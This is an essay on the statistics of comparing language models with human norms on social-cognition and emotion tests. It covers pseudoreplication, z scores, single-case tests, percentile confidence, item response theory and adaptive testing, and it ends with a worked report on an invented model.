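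The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. The SimBench team suggests that this training rewards a single best answer, so the model loses some of the variety in the text it learned from. Training models to reason may have a similar effect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting disagreement.

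The SimBench result for assistants depends on how the researchers obtained the distributions. They asked these models to state percentages because this worked better than using the probabilities the models gave to each answer. A model might answer "annoyed" every time but correctly give a 60/30/10 split when asked how people answer. Its distance from people would be 0.4 measured by its own answers and zero measured by its stated percentages.

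### Simulating people and advising them

A company that wants to know how customers will take a message needs a simulation that reproduces their disagreement. If the simulated customers all say "annoyed", the company won't learn that 30% of real customers would think the sender was busy.

Someone who asks a model what their colleague meant has a different need. Suppose the split among readers matches the true odds. A model that reproduces this split, telling 60% of users that the colleague is annoyed and giving the rest other readings, would be right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always gives the most likely reading. Better still, the model could say that the colleague is probably annoyed but may just be busy, so the user can ask before taking offence.

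The split in readers' answers may not match the true odds, though. If most people mistake a nervous smile for a happy one, an adviser that reports their split will be too confident in the wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore check an adviser's stated confidence against what people meant, where they can find out. Answers given with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time.

Ying and colleagues accept that matching human errors can be counterproductive when a question has a right answer, and they see the strongest case for their approach in subjective matters such as humour and morality. That seems right, but many questions in social cognition fall in between, such as what the colleague felt, which has a right answer even if her email doesn't reveal it.

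### One favour, two answers

People can also disagree because they see an event from different sides. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (October 2026) gave 48 Chinese university students 24 stories about everyday help, each in four versions. In one story, a student shares an umbrella with a deskmate in a downpour. Half of the students read the stories as the helper and half as the recipient. Both groups rated the recipient's gratitude on a five-point scale.

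Recipients averaged 4.16 and helpers 3.41, a gap of 0.756 in the study's statistical model. With only 24 people on each side, the true gap could plausibly be between 0.42 and 1.09. The gap was largest when the help wasn't needed (0.97) and smallest when the need was pressing (0.54).

The researchers gave the same texts to 12 models from six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao), with 30 runs per text and extended reasoning switched off. The models responded strongly to the situation, rating gratitude 1.16 to 1.83 points higher when the need was pressing than when there was none, compared with 1.33 points for people. But the gap between recipients and helpers was smaller in every model than in people, ranging from 0.05 in DeepSeek-Flash to 0.73 in Doubao-2.1-Pro. For 11 of the 12 models, the difference from people was too large to attribute to chance.

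Telling the models that they were Chinese university students increased the gap by only 0.10 on average, compared with an average shortfall of 0.44. Models from Chinese companies did no better as a group than the others, although the stories were in Chinese and set on a Chinese campus.

A single answer key would hide this result. If the test makers averaged all the human ratings, the correct answer would be about 3.8, and a model that gave 3.8 from both sides would look perfect.

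A small gap is less clearly a fault. Recipients rated their own imagined gratitude, while helpers had to guess somebody else's. If the recipients were right, the helpers underestimated how grateful people would be. The researchers acknowledge that modesty may also have lowered the helpers' ratings. A model that gave the recipients' rating in both roles would show no gap. It would simulate a helper poorly, but it could give a real helper a better idea of how much the other person appreciated the favour.

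## How can one model be placed in a distribution of people?

After choosing the people and the scoring key, researchers must then work out where a model's score falls among the people's scores. Each person usually takes a test once, while a model can take it hundreds of times. Those scores describe one test taker precisely, but they don't show how test takers differ. In this respect, a model is like a single patient whose score a psychologist compares with norms.

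### Runs are not people

Schlegel and colleagues gave each of their five tests to six models, ten times per model, and used t tests to compare the 60 scores on each test with people's scores. For the test of managing emotions (STEM), the human sample was 112 students, and the reported t test has 112 + 60 − 2 = 170 degrees of freedom. The t test therefore treats the 60 runs as 60 separate test takers. But DeepSeek V3 got exactly the same score in all ten runs on two of the five tests, so nine of its ten runs on those tests showed only that its score was consistent.

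Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes counting repeated runs of one model as separate participants as pseudoreplication. Similarly, a person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment provides 40 observations but is still one participant. To draw conclusions about models, researchers can average each model's runs and count the model once. If a study tests fewer than about five models, Lin advises treating the results as a description of those models only.

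Correcting the mistake wouldn't overturn Schlegel's main result. If each model counts once, the same formula gives a t of about 9 for the STEM, down from 25.5 but still far beyond chance. The effect size is a bigger problem. The reported $d$ of 4.08 divides the gap by a blend of the people's standard deviation (7 percentage points) and the runs' (5 points). Dividing by the people's alone gives 3.7. The reported $d$ also depends on the number of runs. With 100 per model and the same averages and spreads, it would have been about 4.8. To describe a model's place among people, researchers should use the people's standard deviation, as Hou's team did in CogBattery.

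The published averages also allow a rough comparison of how much runs, models and people vary. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Test | Runs of the same model | Averages of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Emotion knowledge | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| Regulating one's own emotions | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Managing other people's emotions | 4 | 7 | 18 |

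People vary far more than runs do, so a standard deviation calculated from runs can't stand in for one calculated from people.

### Prompts, items and versions

Averaging over runs removes the randomness in how a model picks its words, which Lin notes can persist even at the setting meant to eliminate it. It doesn't remove the effect of how the prompt is worded. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". A hundred runs with one label would give a precise average for that label only. Researchers therefore need to test several wordings that mean the same thing.

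More runs don't make up for a small number of items either, because repeating the same items doesn't show how much a model's score would vary with different ones. DeepSeek V3 scored 90% on the 20 items about emotion knowledge in every run. If its long-run accuracy on such questions is 90%, its score on a new set of 20 would typically differ from that by about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/20}$, or 6.7 percentage points.

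Models also change while keeping their names. Lin describes large shifts in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. A percentile therefore applies to one version on one date, and a newer version has to be tested again.

### A z score of 4.2

Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, tested ChatGPT-4 much as a clinician would test a patient. They gave it the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which has 20 short scenes. People normally describe how they and the other person would feel in each scene. Each scene earns up to five points, for a maximum of 100.

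ChatGPT-4 scored 97. The norms came from 750 French people, among whom the 244 men averaged 56.21 with a standard deviation of 9.70. Compared with them,

$$z = \frac{97 - 56.21}{9.70} = 4.2.$$

Compared with the 506 women, who averaged 58.94, the z score was 4.15. Google's Bard also scored 97.

A score of 97 is 4.2 standard deviations above the French men's average. If the men's scores follow a bell curve, only about one man in 75,000 would do as well. But a sample of 244 men is too small to show whether the curve holds that far out, and the highest possible score is only 4.5 standard deviations above their average. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most $1/(1 + z^2)$ of a group can score $z$ or more standard deviations above its average. For a z score of 4.2 that is 5.4%, so the average and standard deviation alone guarantee only that 97 is in the top 5.4% of these men.

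The score doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 was more aware of emotions than nearly all French men, partly because the model took a different test. The researchers reasoned that a model has no feelings to report, so they asked it how "a human" would feel. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because points depend on the emotional states an answer mentions and the prompt allowed answers of any length. In a scenario where a boss criticises the human's work, ChatGPT-4 suggested that the human might feel disappointed, embarrassed, anxious, defensive or hurt. Someone describing their own reaction might name one or two of these.

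The paper also reports that the difference was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). This means that a randomly chosen French man would be very unlikely to score 97, if scores follow a bell curve. The result is therefore evidence only against the hypothesis that ChatGPT-4's score was drawn at random from the scores of French men, which nobody had proposed.

The same kind of statistical test can make a model look human too easily. On the Eyes Test, ChatGPT-4 scored 26 and 27 in two attempts, and the researchers found no significant difference from the general population's average of 26.2. The standard deviation was 3.6, so any score from 20 to 33 would have given that result. The paper treats scores below 22 as a sign of significant impairment, so a model could have scored as impaired without differing significantly from the general population.

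### The single-case test

An ordinary z score treats the average and standard deviation of the normative sample as exact. This is reasonable for hundreds of people but not for 20. Crawford and Howell proposed a correction for comparing one patient with a small sample:

$$t = \frac{x - M}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

where $x$ is the patient's score, $M$ and $s$ are the sample's average and standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of people in it. The 1 under the square root represents the variation between individuals, and $1/n$ represents the uncertainty about the average. The researcher then looks up the result in a t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than a bell curve because $s$ is uncertain too.

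On the invented 20-item test, a score of 18 has a z score of 2 against the city's adults, which implies that 2.3% of them score higher. If the norms came from 20 people, $t$ is 1.95 and the estimate rises to 3.3%. With five people, it rises to about 7%. For the 244 French men, the correction barely changes the result.

The statistical test assumes that the people are a random sample from the population of interest and that their scores follow a bell curve, so it is unsuitable when most people get full marks. It also assumes that the new test taker took the same test under the same conditions. Clinicians use it to judge whether a patient's score would be unusual in a healthy person. A model is not a member of the population, so it makes more sense to use the calculation to estimate how many people would outscore the model than to test whether the model "differs from humans".

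### How precise is a percentile?

Researchers can avoid assuming that scores follow a bell curve by counting how many people the model outscores, but a count from a small sample is imprecise. About 50 people took each of Strachan's tests. Suppose a model had outscored all 50 on one test. If 6% of the population would outscore that model, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes none of those people is $0.94^{50}$, or about 4.5%. Outscoring all 50 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of people would outscore the model.

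By the same calculation, to support a claim that it is in the top 1%, a model must outscore all of 299 people. For the top 0.1%, it must outscore all of about 3,000.

The table gives 95% confidence limits for the share of the population that a model outscores.

| People in the sample | If the model beats 84% of them | If it beats all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% to 92% | at least 94.2% |
| 200 | 78% to 88% | at least 98.5% |
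| 1,000 | 82% to 86% | at least 99.7% |

Running the model more times doesn't narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty is about the human distribution. The intervals also assume random sampling, so a thousand volunteers who differ from the population will give a narrow interval around the wrong figure.

### One scale for people and items

A percentile applies to one set of items. Item response theory tries to get around this by placing people's abilities and items' difficulties on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, someone with ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

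$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and someone two units above passes 88% of the time. Once researchers know the items' difficulties, they can compare people who took different items.

Placing a model in a distribution of people works only if each item is equally hard for people of equal ability, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call a failure of this condition differential item functioning. For example, a story that depends on the rules of cricket would probably be harder for Americans than for English people who are equally good at understanding others.

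*Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to compare models with people. It estimates each item's difficulty once from people's answers and once from models' answers, then correlates the two sets of estimates. In simulations with 50 items and 200 test takers per group, the correlation was about 0.95 when the items worked the same way in both groups, even if one group was less able. It fell to 0.81 when ten items worked differently and to 0.37 when all of them did.

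Comparing total scores can miss such differences completely. The researchers shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among a set of mathematics questions. Every pupil kept the same total, so the distribution of scores was unchanged, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after the shuffle was only 0.07.

They then asked models to imitate people with particular characteristics, such as an 11-year-old girl eligible for free school meals. In mathematics, item difficulties correlated at 0.93 between samples of real pupils, but at no more than 0.58 between pupils and a model. For toddlers' vocabulary the figures were 0.97 and 0.61, and for people learning Spanish on an app they were 0.74 and 0.43. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of these tests measured social cognition. But Schlegel's correlation of 0.46 between people's and models' success rates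 on emotion items also suggests that different items are hard for people and for models.

A model may still be able to predict which items people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) separately measures whether models can predict how hard an item is for people and whether they have trouble with the same items as people do. A model that could predict difficulty might help to write a test, but that wouldn't justify placing the model on the human scale.

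Even a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough, because wording that made every item easier for models by the same amount wouldn't change it. To rule this out, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as how well the model understands people in conversations. Lin considers direct comparisons between people and models uninterpretable without measurement invariance. This objection applies to claims about ability, but not to a percentile on a particular set of questions.

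### An adaptive test

Item response theory also makes adaptive testing possible. After each answer, a computer updates its estimate of the test taker's ability and picks an item of about that difficulty, so few items are much too easy or too hard. This is useful for testing a model, whose ability may be unknown in advance.

*The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* (Klein and Kovacs, 2024) compares two chatbots with people on a vocabulary test. Each item lists several words, and the test taker picks the two closest in meaning. ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Microsoft's Bing (based on GPT-4) each took a 20-item test three times. Their scores were 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations above the average of 9,093 people, or between the 92nd and 96th percentiles.

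That sample was not representative. Most groups of native speakers averaged well above the overall mean, while non-native speakers averaged close to it, so non-native speakers were probably the majority. The paper gives average scores by schooling and first language. If scores vary as much within each group as in the whole sample, a typical model score of 1.6 corresponds to the following percentiles.

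| Comparison group | Group average (z score) | Model's approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 95th |
| Non-native speakers, high school | −0.09 | 95th |
| Native speakers, high school | 0.59 | 84th |
| Native speakers, university diploma | 0.85 | 77th |
| Native speakers, doctorate | 1.23 | 64th |

The models beat the average native speaker with a doctorate, as Klein and Kovacs report, but roughly a third of that group would probably have outscored them.

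Total scores were stable, but when an item came up in more than one session, the models answered it inconsistently in 14 of 33 cases (42%). Klein and Kovacs consider this unlike the behaviour of human test takers and ask whether reliability means the same thing for a model. The adaptive method explains part of the inconsistency, because it favours items that a test taker of the estimated ability has about a 50% chance of passing. If a model had that chance each time, independently of its earlier answers, two of its answers to the same item would disagree half the time.

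For people, however, the 50% mostly describes differences between individuals. Half of the people at a given level know the word, and someone who knows it today will probably know it tomorrow. A person with stable knowledge and a model whose answers vary from session to session can therefore get the same score.

The models also made mistakes that people rarely make. One model was asked to choose from a list that included "large" but not "big", and it answered "large and big". Klein and Kovacs want to know whether such items work differently for models, but they estimate that a proper check would require several hundred models. Hundreds of runs of one model wouldn't be enough, and several hundred versions of a few closely related models would only partly solve the problem. A more practical check for a single model is to compare its answers with those of people who have the same total score.

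### General scales

When researchers estimate how difficult questions are from models' answers, the estimates depend on which models they tested and soon go out of date as new models appear. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this by judging the questions directly. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities and kinds of knowledge, each running from level 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. A model's ability score, which doesn't change when other models are added, is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level of any other ability.

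One of the rubrics covers "mind modelling and social cognition". On this scale, models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did clearly better than the others. However, Zhou and colleagues caution in the 2025 preprint of the paper that this result rests on only about 300 questions, and most of the benchmarks they collected made no demand on social cognition.

These levels also aren't human norms. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that a tenth as many people would succeed at each extra level. Under that rule, about one person in 3,000 would pass a level 4 question. But the preprint suggests that the false belief task may belong at level 4, and nearly every adult passes it, so success at level 4 can't be that rare for social cognition.

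Romero and colleagues tried to tie the levels to the world's population. They collected people's results on school tests and reasoning tests, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do on each question. To check the method, they had models estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on this test.

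The calibration failed for social cognition. Questions with higher ratings came out as easier for people, probably because there were too few questions at levels 3 and 4. None of the human data came from a test designed to measure social cognition, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the rubric is sound. For now, the general scales can help show what a benchmark demands and predict which questions a model will get wrong, but they can't give a model a percentile for social cognition.

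### A report on an invented model

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 new stories, each scored right or wrong. A random sample of 400 adults from one country takes the same test and averages 26, with a standard deviation of 5. Before anyone sees a score, the developer chooses five wordings of the instructions, then runs the model 20 times with each. The model averages 32, higher than 352 of the 400 adults (88%), counting each adult who scored exactly 32 as half.

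The report should show how far that figure could move, and why.

| Source of uncertainty | Model's score | Share of adults it outscores |
|---|---|---|
| Which adults were sampled (95% interval) | 32 | 84% to 91% |
| Typical runs with one wording | 31 to 33 | 84% to 92% |
| Least and most favourable wordings | 29.5 and 33.5 | 76% and 93% |

Here the wording matters more than the sampling of people, so reporting only the interval of 84% to 91% would make the result look too certain. The developer could also give the model and the same adults a second set of stories to check whether the model's rank depends on these 40 stories.

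The percentile also depends on the comparison group. Besides dividing the sample by education, the developer tests 40 trained counsellors separately.

| Comparison group | People the model outscores | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 352 of 400 | 88% | 84% to 91% |
| Adults without a degree | 235 of 250 | 94% | 90% to 96% |
| Adults with a degree | 117 of 150 | 78% | 71% to 84% |
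| Counsellors | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |

The counsellor sample is too small to show whether the model is better or worse than a typical counsellor.

Finally, the developer compares the model's answers with those of adults who scored between 31 and 33.

| Stories, by difficulty for people | Adults with similar totals, correct | Model, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easiest | 98% | 80% |
| 20 in the middle | 83% | 75% |
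| 10 hardest | 56% | 90% |

Both columns average 32 out of 40, but the model does better on the hardest stories and worse on the easiest. In every run, it fails two easy stories in which a character watches an object being moved. If adults with similar totals fail each easy story 2% of the time, only about one in 60 would fail two or more of the ten. The model would rank lower on a test with more easy stories and higher on one with more hard stories.

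The developer could then write: "On these 40 stories, the model typically outscores about 88% of adults in this country, or between 76% and 93% depending on the wording of the instructions. It consistently fails two stories that almost everyone passes."
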